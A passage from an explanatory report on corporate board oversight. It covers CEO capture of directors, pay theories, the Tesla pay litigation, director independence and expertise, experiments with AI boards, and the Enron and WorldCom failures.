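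Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Share prices also reacted less favourably to new independent directors if the chief executive had helped to select them. These directors all passed the formal test of independence, so investors apparently cared who had chosen them. But investors may also have been reacting to what the appointment revealed about the chief executive's power in general.

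### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured capture by the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. They called these directors co-opted because the chief executive probably helped appoint them. Their data covered the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted, including about half of the independent directors.

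Co-opted boards were much less likely to dismiss the chief executive over poor share returns. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, the link between returns and forced departures weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, the link nearly disappeared. The same rise in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year. The pay was no more closely tied to performance, so the increase did not compensate for extra risk. Capital investment was also 3% higher, although Coles and colleagues could not tell whether this harmed shareholders.

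The usual measure of board independence explained little about chief executives' dismissals or pay. But dismissals were more closely tied to poor results, and pay was lower, on boards with a larger share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. These directors had usually taken part in hiring him.

These patterns could arise without capture, because a talented chief executive stays longer and earns more, and more directors join in the meantime. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that tenure would predict, and their main results survived. They also studied the 2002 stock exchange rules that required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who were by definition co-opted, and the results were broadly similar.

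The estimate for dismissals is still probably too high. Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, and we can't tell who chose a director from the date of appointment. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Jenter and Lewellen's finding that a bad year counts about as much toward dismissal in a chief executive's tenth year as in the early ones. If the estimate were right, boards should be far more forgiving by the tenth year, because co-opted directors probably hold most of the seats by then.

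### Friends and flattery

A director can have no financial tie to the company and still be the chief executive's friend. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies, such as attending the same university, coming from the same region or having served in the military. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less than boards that passed only the conventional one, and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

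In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate found that powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors from their own networks. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in boards that followed directors' deaths and retirements. Ties to the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially where shareholders had few other protections, and companies with more of these ties made more acquisitions that destroyed value. Friendly directors may hear more from the chief executive, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts, but on this evidence the benefit did not usually make up for the weaker oversight.

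James Westphal surveyed directors and executives to study behaviour that leaves no public record. In *Board Games* (1998), he found that chief executives responded to more independent boards with more flattery and personal persuasion, which offset some of the effect of that independence on pay and strategy. In *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), Westphal and Poonam Khanna found that when directors had helped to limit management's power at one company, their colleagues on other boards left them out of informal meetings and asked for their opinions less often. These directors then became less likely to support similar limits elsewhere.

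Directors can also fail to act when nobody has won them over. Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) found in *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* that directors of struggling companies kept quiet because they underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their worries. All these surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, so they probably understate flattery and exclusion, which few people like to confess.

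### Does high pay show that boards are captured?

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that executives have a large influence over their own pay. Directors want to keep their seats, depend on the chief executive's goodwill and bear almost none of the cost of overpaying. In this theory, which they called managerial power, outrage is the main limit on pay, because a scandalous award embarrasses the directors who approved it. Boards therefore have a reason to disguise pay, for example as generous pensions or as stock options that gain value whenever the whole market rises. Rewards for luck and the higher pay that co-opted boards give executives both fit this theory well.

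The rival view, optimal contracting, is that boards bargain for shareholders and choose the pay that attracts and motivates executives at the lowest cost. Holmström's formula belongs to this tradition.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, explained the growth of pay without any capture. A slightly better manager adds more dollars to a larger company, so the largest companies outbid the rest for the best managers. In their main calibration, a chief executive's pay is

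*D* × *M*^(2/3) × *S*^(1/3)

where *S* is the value of the executive's own company, *M* is the value of a typical large company, and *D* is a constant. If one company grows sixfold while the others stand still, its chief executive's pay rises by only about 80%. If all of them grow sixfold, pay rises sixfold, which is roughly what happened to both company values and pay in the United States between 1980 and 2003.

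Chief executives can differ very little in talent. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, though that is still $16 million at a company worth $100 billion.

The company-size model fits earlier decades badly. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found in *Executive Compensation* (2010) that American companies grew a great deal from the 1940s to the 1970s while executive pay hardly moved. The managerial power account also fits the timing poorly, because boards were becoming formally more independent while pay was rising fastest. Company size may explain much of the sixfold rise, while capture may explain why one company pays more than another of the same size. If the 7% difference in Coles and colleagues' data is typical, capture usually adds a modest amount to pay.

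Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong managers, weak boards?*, accepted that boards are often friendly to executives but doubted that friendly boards had systematically failed shareholders. They extended their earlier case for friendly boards by arguing that light monitoring can be best when the chief executive owns few shares. They also found that board independence falls and then rises as a chief executive's tenure and shareholding grow, whereas simple capture would predict a steady fall with tenure. Their argument shows that friendliness alone does not prove failure, but it does not justify a board that never asks whether an award is necessary.

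### Tesla's 2018 pay award

A lawsuit over the pay of Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla, produced testimony about how executives gain influence over their boards. In January 2018, when Musk owned 21.9% of the company, the board granted him stock options in 12 instalments, each for 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn each instalment, he had to raise Tesla's market value by another $50 billion and meet a target for revenue or profit. The award could be worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median at comparable companies. A majority of the shareholders without a stake in the outcome approved it.

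Shareholder Richard Tornetta sued, and in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for him and cancelled the award. Her opinion, *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), examined each of the six directors responsible for the award.

| Director | Role | Ties to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Chaired the pay committee | Known Musk for over 15 years; close friend of Musk's brother; made over $200 million from some of his Tesla options |
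| Antonio Gracias | Pay committee | Close friend who spent holidays with Musk's family; Tesla shares worth about $1 billion in 2021 |
| Robyn Denholm | Pay committee | No personal friendship; later made $280 million from options she received as a director, which she called "life-changing" |
| Brad Buss | Pay committee | No personal friendship; owed about 44% of his wealth to Musk's companies |
| James Murdoch | Other director | Friend who had taken family holidays with Musk |
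| Linda Johnson Rice | Other director | Joined on Gracias's recommendation |

Musk proposed the basic terms to Ehrenpreis by telephone in April 2017. Tesla's staff had already modelled them when the pay committee first discussed his pay in June, but nobody showed the committee any terms at that meeting. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, who had been Musk's divorce lawyer, did much of the work. Musk sped up or delayed the process as it suited him. Ehrenpreis told the court that "we were not on different sides of things", and Musk testified that he was "negotiating against myself" when he later reduced his request on his own initiative.

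In August 2017, the committee's consultants asked whether Musk needed more pay, given the shares he already had. McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed the question. Musk's existing stake would gain over $10 billion each time Tesla's value rose by $50 billion, and he testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award. The directors also didn't ask him to commit a set amount of time to Tesla, even though he was running the rocket company SpaceX as well. They could have raised both issues without knowing anything about cars.

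McCormick concluded that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for this transaction. The directors therefore lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that the award was fair. The shareholders' approval did not help them, because Tesla had described key directors as independent and had not disclosed how the terms came about.

The directors' best defence was Tesla's results. They said they had offered Musk about 6% more of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. Tesla had met every target by early 2023, according to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*. McCormick answered that the directors had not shown the award caused the growth. Gracias and Denholm also held Tesla shares or options, which gave them some reason to care about the share price. The evidence is strong that nobody bargained for shareholders,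 but how much this cost them is much less certain because the directors never found out what Musk would have accepted.

### The votes and the reversal

Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve the award again in June 2024, after the ruling publicised the directors' ties. 72% voted in favour, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025). That December, McCormick refused to revise her decision, as Reynolds (2024) reported in *Chancery rejects Musk's reasons to revise ruling on Tesla pay plan*.

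Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award on 19 December 2025, when it was worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. The court held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it granted Tornetta $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether the defendants were liable, according to the law firm Morris James (2026). They did not decide whether the award was fair or whether the second vote had ratified it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). The court therefore neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's findings about the board.

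Tesla had meanwhile moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas with shareholders' approval. In May 2025, the board used a new Texas law to stop anyone with less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. A stake that size was then worth more than $30 billion, while Tornetta had owned nine shares.

### The 2025 award and the SpaceX merger

NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk's $1.8tr pay package* (2025) reported that shareholders approved another award for Musk in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion. More than 75% of the votes were in favour, and Texas law allowed Musk to vote his own shares. The award consists of about 424 million shares in 12 instalments. To earn them all, he must raise Tesla's value nearly eightfold and meet targets such as putting a million robotaxis on the road.

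Musk said openly that he wanted votes more than money. He planned to build an army of robots and asked investors on an October 2025 call, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" The full pay award would give him about 29% of the votes (Kirkham, 2026, *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*). By November 2026, he had met none of the award's targets.

A merger with SpaceX could give Musk control of Tesla without his meeting any of the targets in his Tesla award. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in the summer of 2026, its board granted him shares that he can vote immediately but can sell only if he achieves goals such as settling a million people on Mars. He holds 85% of the votes at SpaceX. Kirkham cites an estimate by the bank Barclays that, if SpaceX bought Tesla at current values, Musk would own 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes. The sale would also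 remove the operational targets from his Tesla award, leaving only those for market value.

The boards of Tesla and SpaceX have each formed a special committee to negotiate a possible merger. Denholm, who has chaired Tesla's board since 2018, leads its committee. The chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board, according to *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026). Musk says he has withdrawn from the talks, but SpaceX says any deal needs his approval, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬* (李, 2026).

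On 3 December 2026, Tesla's shareholders re-elected Musk and Denholm as directors for three years and endorsed executives' 2025 pay in an advisory vote. Tesla and SpaceX had not yet agreed on merger terms. A merger would need approval from the holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk owns almost a fifth of those shares, so if his votes count, he would need support from the holders of only about three-eighths of the rest.

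## Do independent or expert directors oversee better?

A board can fail because its directors don't want to challenge executives, or because they don't know enough to do so. Directors who were more independent of Elon Musk might have bargained harder over his 2018 pay award. Nobody accused Trans Union's outside directors of self-dealing, but they approved the company's sale without asking how the chief executive had arrived at the price. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. People who know an industry well have usually worked in it and may have friends or clients there, while a director with no ties to the company has to learn about it largely from its executives.

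### The rules adopted after 2002

American reformers emphasized independence over expertise. After accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, which rules out anyone who takes consulting fees from the company. It does not require the committee to include a financial expert, but the company must disclose whether it does and, if not, explain why.

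The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then wrote wider rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, approved in November 2003. Independent directors had to make up a majority of the board, control decisions on executive pay and nominations, and meet regularly without executives. Under the New York exchange's rules, people had to wait three years to count as independent if they had worked for the company or if it had paid them more than $100,000 a year, apart from directors' fees. Companies with a majority shareholder were exempt from most of these requirements. The rules did not cover friendship with the chief executive or knowledge of the business.

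According to *The changing nature of corporate board activity*, the evidence on whether such reforms made boards more effective is inconclusive. The paper suggests that independent directors may be more willing to question managers, but have fewer chances to do so if they spend more of their time in committees that managers don't sit on.

### Cheap and costly information

The effect of independence is hard to measure because companies choose their own directors. If struggling companies bring in outsiders, the outsiders will seem to cause bad results. The new rules helped with this problem because they forced some companies to change their boards and left others alone. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared the two groups between 2000 and 2005. They identified the companies under pressure to change as those whose audit committees in 2000, before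 the law existed, would have broken it.

Duchin and colleagues also measured how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They counted a company as easier to learn about if many stock analysts followed it and the analysts' profit forecasts agreed with each other and proved accurate. Adding outsiders to the board improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about. They explain that well-informed outsiders can restrain executives, but badly informed ones may push a company into unprofitable decisions.

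The method amounts to estimating the effect of each extra percentage point of outsiders as

*b* − *c* × *K*

where *K* is the company's rank on information cost, from 0 for the most transparent to 1 for the most opaque. To take invented figures, let *b* be 0.1 and *c* be 0.2. Raising the share of outsiders by 10 percentage points would then add 1 point to the return on assets at the most transparent company, do nothing at the middle one, and take away 1 point at the most opaque. A study that looked only at the average would find no effect at all. This may be why so many earlier studies found no clear link between independence and performance.

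Analyst coverage is an imperfect gauge because directors can ask questions that analysts can't. Companies with few analysts also tend to be small, and the new accounting rules cost small companies proportionately more. That would distort the comparison only if the cost was a heavier burden for small companies that had to change their boards than for other small companies. It might have been, since companies with lax audit committees may have had more accounting problems to fix.

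Even so, this is better evidence than simply comparing more and less independent boards, and it supports Adams and Ferreira's warning that independence will not improve oversight unless directors have good information. Duchin and colleagues also found that companies chose their boards as if they understood this, which makes a uniform rule look like a mistake for companies that are hard to understand. But executives who wanted a weak board could also claim that their company is hard to understand.

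More monitoring can also make a board less useful as an adviser. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards paid chief executives less excess compensation and tied dismissals more closely to performance, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the boards gave weaker strategic advice. Directors have limited hours, so monitoring leaves less time for advising, and executives may be slower to consult directors who spend most of their time checking up on them.

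### What independent directors know

Executives who want to act against shareholders can withhold information from independent directors. Ravina and Sapienza (2009), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, looked for signs of this in directors' trades in their own company's shares. Directors who know only what the public knows should not, on average, beat the market, so those who do probably know more.

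Independent directors earned substantial abnormal returns when they bought their own company's shares, meaning returns above those expected given the market and the shares' risk. At most horizons they earned only slightly less than executives of the same company. Audit committee members did better than other independent directors, which suggests that they learned something from their committee work.

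These results count against the idea that independent directors are usually ignorant. But Ravina and Sapienza also found that the gap between executives and independent directors was wider at companies with the weakest governance, so independent directors were at the greatest disadvantage where shareholders most needed them. Trades show only whether a director knew roughly where the share price was heading, and a director can expect good results without being able to tell whether a particular acquisition is sensible. A director who profits from inside knowledge also may not have used it on shareholders' behalf.

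How investors react to a director's sudden death gives some idea of how much they valued the director. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, collected 229 sudden deaths of American directors between 1994 and 2007, including 108 independent directors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died, or about $35 million at a company of average size, according to HKUST (2011), the Hong Kong university where Nielsen worked. An earlier draft of the paper, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008), used a somewhat larger sample and found no significant reaction to the deaths of executives on the board or of outsiders with business ties to the company.

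To check whether independent directors are simply abler people, Nguyen and Nielsen compared the same directors in both roles, using people who were independent at one company but not at another. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* puts the resulting estimate at about 5% of a company's value. That figure comes from only 30 directors, and it is hard to believe that one part-time director among nine is usually worth so much. The post adds that prices fell further if the current chief executive had not appointed the director, which fits the evidence on co-opted boards.

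Well-connected directors may account for most of the 0.85% average fall in share prices after an independent director dies, since Fogel, Ma and Morck found a significant fall only when the director was well connected. If one independent director in five is well connected and only those directors' deaths lower share prices, a fall of about 4% after each would produce that average. The legal test of independence does not measure these connections.

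### Directors who know the industry

Studies of directors' industry experience are mostly encouraging. Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu found in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015) that companies manipulated their earnings less when an independent director with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Chief executives received less excess pay when more such directors sat on the pay committee, and their dismissal was more closely linked to poor results when more sat on the whole board.

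*Board Expertise* (2014), by Nishant Dass and colleagues, linked higher company value to directors who had worked in the company's supplier or customer industries. The link was stronger at companies that outsiders found hard to understand. So industry knowledge seems most useful at the opaque companies where, according to Duchin and colleagues, ordinary outside directors do harm. But better companies may attract better-qualified directors, and neither study used a legal change as sharp as the one Duchin and colleagues relied on.

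The supply of experts is also limited. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, which rules out many of the people who know an industry best. Companies can appoint famous people instead, as the blood-testing company Theranos did with former statesmen and generals.

### Bankers on boards

Financial experts can advise a company on borrowing, but many of them work for institutions that profit when it borrows. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate examined large American companies in *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008). After commercial bankers joined a board, the company raised more outside funding, and its investment depended less on the cash it had available. But the extra funding went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, rather than to those that needed money for profitable projects.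 Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions.

A bank can profit from lending to a company that invests the money badly, as long as the company can repay. Say a company borrows $100 million at 5% and builds a factory that earns 2%. The bank collects $5 million a year in interest, while the shareholders lose $3 million. A banker on the board could honestly favour the loan, because lenders habitually ask whether a company can repay, and this one can. Shareholders who know little about finance will find it hard to recognise this advice as bad, since it comes from the director best qualified to give it.

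In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied American banks before and during the 2008 crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse once it came. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked these experts to rubber-stamp their plans.

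The experts may have been doing what shareholders wanted. Consider a bank with $100 of assets, funded by $95 from depositors and other lenders and $5 from shareholders. A gamble with even odds of gaining $10 or losing $12 has an expected loss of $1. But the shareholders gain $10 if it succeeds and lose only their $5 if it fails, so on average they gain $2.50. Lenders or the government bear the other $7 of any loss. A director who understood the gamble and cared only about shareholders would approve it. A less expert director might refuse out of caution.

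Alternatively, the experts may have shared management's mistakes. People who spend their careers in the same business tend to learn the same models, and few bankers before 2008 planned for a nationwide fall in US house prices. Adding another expert with the same training would not have corrected that error, and might have made the board more confident in it. This explanation is hard to separate from the first using the American data, because both predict more risk before the crisis and heavier losses after it.

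By contrast, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum found in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009) that among Germany's 29 largest banks, those with less competent supervisory boards lost more in the crisis. Board members at state-owned banks had less experience in finance and management, and state ownership itself may have contributed to some of the losses. Still, a board needs enough expertise to understand what the bank is buying. Whether more expertise than that leads to more caution depends on whose money is at risk and whether any of the experts disagree with management.

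### An AI board in an experiment

AI systems could give directors expertise without a banker's or supplier's interests. Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School and Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD led an experiment on how well such systems handle a board's work. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots each considered the same business case. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment's AI board as several software agents that followed standard board procedure and shared a structured memory.

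In *Aye, robot*, Stern (2026) describes a comparison of human boards with an AI board, each given the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors judged the boards on eight criteria: the quality of decisions, how practical they were, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of these. Assessors thought the human boards drifted between options and made little use of the board papers, while the AI board cited figures, reconciled discrepancies and set out next steps. The AI board did worse on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance.

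One AI board is a small sample. If AI boards were no better than human ones on average, a single AI board would still come first out of seven on a given criterion one time in seven. The results on the eight criteria are also not independent, because the same assessors judged the same meeting. They assessed how the boards worked and what they decided, but no real company carried out the decisions. AI assessors may also favour the orderly prose that AI systems produce.

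The larger difficulty is that a business case comes with its facts already collected. Stadler and Reeves (2025) point out in *When AI Gets a Board Seat* that executives outside the laboratory often work with insufficient or inaccurate data. Directors get much of their data from the people they oversee. An AI system can read all 220 pages of an average board pack and notice that two figures are inconsistent, but it can't easily tell that a study is missing if the finance chief never sent it. Chief executives can use AI too, and in Ferreira and Li's model that leads shareholders to choose a friendlier board.

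Shekshnia told Stern that AI could help a board work out alternatives when management offers only one option. This would have helped the Israeli boards, which almost never had a choice. It would not help directors who do not want to know the answer, as Tesla's seemed not to when consultants asked whether Musk needed more pay.

### A voting AI director in Kazakhstan

An AI system called SKAI has had a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, since September 2025. The fund owns stakes in the national railway, the uranium producer Kazatomprom and other large companies. The government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board. The investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a vote on investments in 2014, but Shekshnia and Yakubovich (2025), in *How forward-thinking boards are using AI*, describe it as really a faster data analyst. Delaware would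 not allow either appointment, because its directors must be natural persons.

SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The launch statement calls it an independent member. But it runs on a computer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and much of its material is papers that went to earlier boards. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, and the four it counts as independent are all human. The national railway's draft listing document, in its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, says the government appointed SKAI "on a pilot basis".

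At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the government's account, adds that the number of contracts rose from 414 to 7,227 while the number of producers fell slightly. The account doesn't explain the jump in contracts, which looks like a misprint or a change in how the fund counts them. A careful director would ask which it was. Management ordinarily reports figures like these, and directors are supposed to question them.

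SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund lists each member's attendance but not their votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether SKAI has ever opposed a proposal. SKAI has one of eight votes on a board that decides by simple majority. It had no seat on the audit committee, which dealt with 51 matters that year, or on the committee for nominations and pay. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, which gives directors little chance to change colleagues' minds.

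The fund's problems have continued. In November 2026, Forbes.kz (2026) reported that the authorities had detained managers at the fund, the railway and Kazatomprom. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that the government appointed a new chief executive for the fund on 1 December, and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, criticised ineffective boards at a meeting the same day. He complained that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks compliance, and that 57% of its purchases without competitive bidding were between its own companies.

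None of this proves that SKAI failed, since the suspected offences may predate it and the board's papers may have contained no evidence of them. But SKAI's first report was about procurement, and an overseer that relies on the fund's own records will have trouble finding what the fund's managers keep out of them. The fund still plans to introduce related AI tools across its companies, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of making up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years.

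## What did the boards of Enron, WorldCom and Theranos miss?

Directors who rely on executives for their facts are most at risk when the executives lie. Enron, an American energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after accounting frauds. Theranos, a blood-testing company, began to collapse in 2015. Investigators and courts gathered documents and testimony about what each board had known. Enron's directors had approved the deals that helped ruin the company, WorldCom's directors did not know about the fraud, and Theranos's directors had lost the power to remove the founder against her will.

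### Enron's partnerships

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the 13 Enron directors its staff interviewed had considerable expertise in accounting, derivatives and complex financing. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school.

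Enron's trading business depended on a good credit rating, so its executives wanted to report steady profits and little debt. They moved assets and debts into separate legal entities. Accounting rules at the time let Enron leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had an investment at risk worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. In 1999, the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, offered to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would act as the outside investor and buy assets Enron wanted off its books.

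*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for a committee that Enron's board had set up, examined the partnerships. The deals that did the most harm were supposed to insure Enron against losses on its investments. If an investment fell from $100 million to $60 million, for example, an outside entity would owe Enron the $40 million difference, so Enron would report no loss. But the entities, most of which Enron called Raptors, would have had to pay mainly with Enron's own shares. When the shares and the investments fell together, the Raptors ran short of money. By then they had supplied more than 80% of the pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

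Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron. The chief executive, Kenneth Lay, could waive this rule for Fastow without the board, but the auditor, Arthur Andersen, insisted that the directors also approve the waiver. An Andersen accountant had asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it.

The directors approved three waivers in 16 months. They granted the first in a one-hour conference call that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They had received the papers by fax three days earlier. The finance committee discussed the second partnership at a 90-minute meeting, and the full board approved it the next day. The day after that, the bank Merrill Lynch sent out the document offering stakes in the partnership, so Fastow had evidently not expected a refusal.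 One director received a copy and threw it away unread. The document named two of Fastow's subordinates as fellow managers, though neither had a waiver, and advertised their inside knowledge of Enron as a reason to invest.

### Questions nobody asked at Enron

Enron's directors believed that controls would keep the partnerships' dealings honest. They expected three senior executives to approve every deal and two board committees to review the deals periodically. One of the executives, Jeffrey Skilling, later testified that he had not known he was supposed to approve them. The other two executives checked procedure and risk, but not whether the terms were fair to Enron. At the first annual review, the audit committee received one page listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it.

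Even these thin papers raised questions that needed little or no expertise:

- **How did the partnership do so much with so little work?** Managers told the finance committee that LJM2 had brought Enron $2 billion in cash flow in six months, and that Fastow spent three hours a week on the partnerships.
- **Why were there four Raptors?** Directors said they knew of only three, but a list that two committees received in February 2001 showed four.
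- **How much was Fastow making?** The chairman of the pay committee, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked an Enron official for the outside income of all top executives. He did not mention Fastow by name, to avoid gossip, and gave up when the figures didn't come.
- **What did the bonuses add up to?** Enron paid almost $750 million in cash bonuses for 2000, when its entire net income was $975 million. Apparently nobody on the pay committee had added up the figures.

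In February 1999, Andersen's partners also warned the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting practices pushed limits or were "at the edge" of what was acceptable, according to the lawyer for one of the partners. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits, and said the partners usually expressed comfort with the deals when the committee asked about them in private.

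### Were the directors deceived?

All 13 directors rejected the conclusion that they had failed in their duties. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, told the Senate that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix problems "that have been concealed from us".

Executives did conceal a great deal from the board. Powers and his colleagues found no evidence that Fastow had told the board how profitable the partnerships were, or that one of his subordinates had a stake in LJM2. In March 2001, executives propped up the Raptors with more than $800 million of rights to Enron shares, apparently without telling the board. That August, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned Lay of a possible accounting scandal. The directors said that managers and Enron's outside lawyers had withheld her warning from them too.

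But nobody hid the conflict of interest. The directors knew that their chief financial officer would be negotiating against his own employer, which should have made them suspicious of everything they later heard about the partnerships. Powers and colleagues therefore faulted the board for failing to demand more information and to understand what it had, rather than for what it was denied. According to the committee's summary, which the U.S. Senate reprinted, Winokur was one of the committee's three members but took no part in judging the board. He told Congress that he disagreed with some of the conclusions, according to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board*.

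Enron's directors learned the most important facts from the press. *Fortune* had questioned the company's opaque accounts in March 2001, and in October the *Wall Street Journal* described the partnerships and Fastow's profits from them. LeMaistre and another director then called Fastow, as they could have done two years earlier, and he admitted to making $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board put Fastow on leave the next day, and Enron filed for bankruptcy less than six weeks later.

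### WorldCom's false figures

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. The company's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies for carrying its customers' calls. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) found that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed staff to reduce these costs on paper. At first they drew down money set aside for future bills. When that ran out, they recorded line costs as investments in equipment.

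A company deducts an ordinary expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years. If WorldCom recorded $800 million of line costs as an investment with a ten-year life, the first quarter's profit would fall by only $20 million. WorldCom's staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002.

The investigators found no evidence that the outside directors knew of the fraud, and nothing in the directors' papers that should have made a reasonable director suspect it. The figures were false but plausible. There were two faint clues. First, reported line costs stayed at about 42% of revenue while the industry slumped, though Andersen, which also audited WorldCom, apparently found this reassuring. Second, managers were making the investment cuts the board had ordered much faster than the accounts showed. Between the first quarters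 of 2001 and 2002, the spending reported to the board fell by 44%, but actual spending fell by 73%. Directors who talked to the people making the cuts might have noticed the difference, although some operating managers who saw it did not suspect fraud either.

WorldCom's directors had little chance of noticing anything wrong. They had almost no contact with employees outside meetings, and the audit committee met for only three to five hours a year. Andersen had privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, and WorldCom's managers had refused to let Andersen's auditors see the main computerised ledger, but there is no sign that Andersen told the committee either fact. Its 2001 report marked all of WorldCom's processes green, meaning effective.

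### Loans to Bernard Ebbers

Directors did know about WorldCom's loans to its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. He had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks to buy other businesses, including timberland and a huge cattle ranch, and pledged his WorldCom shares as security. When the share price fell in 2000, the banks demanded more security or repayment. The board's pay committee lent him $50 million so that he would not have to sell shares, which it feared would push the price down further. By April 2002, WorldCom's loans and guarantees to him had reached about $408 million.

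The committee had not agreed on an interest rate, a repayment date or collateral before the first $50 million was lent. It told the full board only in November, two days after WorldCom had disclosed the loans to the public, and no director objected. Over the next year and a half, the committee met 26 times about Ebbers's finances. One of its members explained his silence about earlier loans in 1994 by saying that Ebbers was a grown-up who could manage his own affairs.

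WorldCom's board did not need to know about telephones or accounting to see that its loans to Ebbers were a bad decision. The company was taking a risk that banks would not take, and it charged him less interest than its own average cost of borrowing. The loans also left Ebbers desperate to keep the share price up, and the largest part of the fraud took place while he was under that pressure.

### How WorldCom's auditors found the fraud

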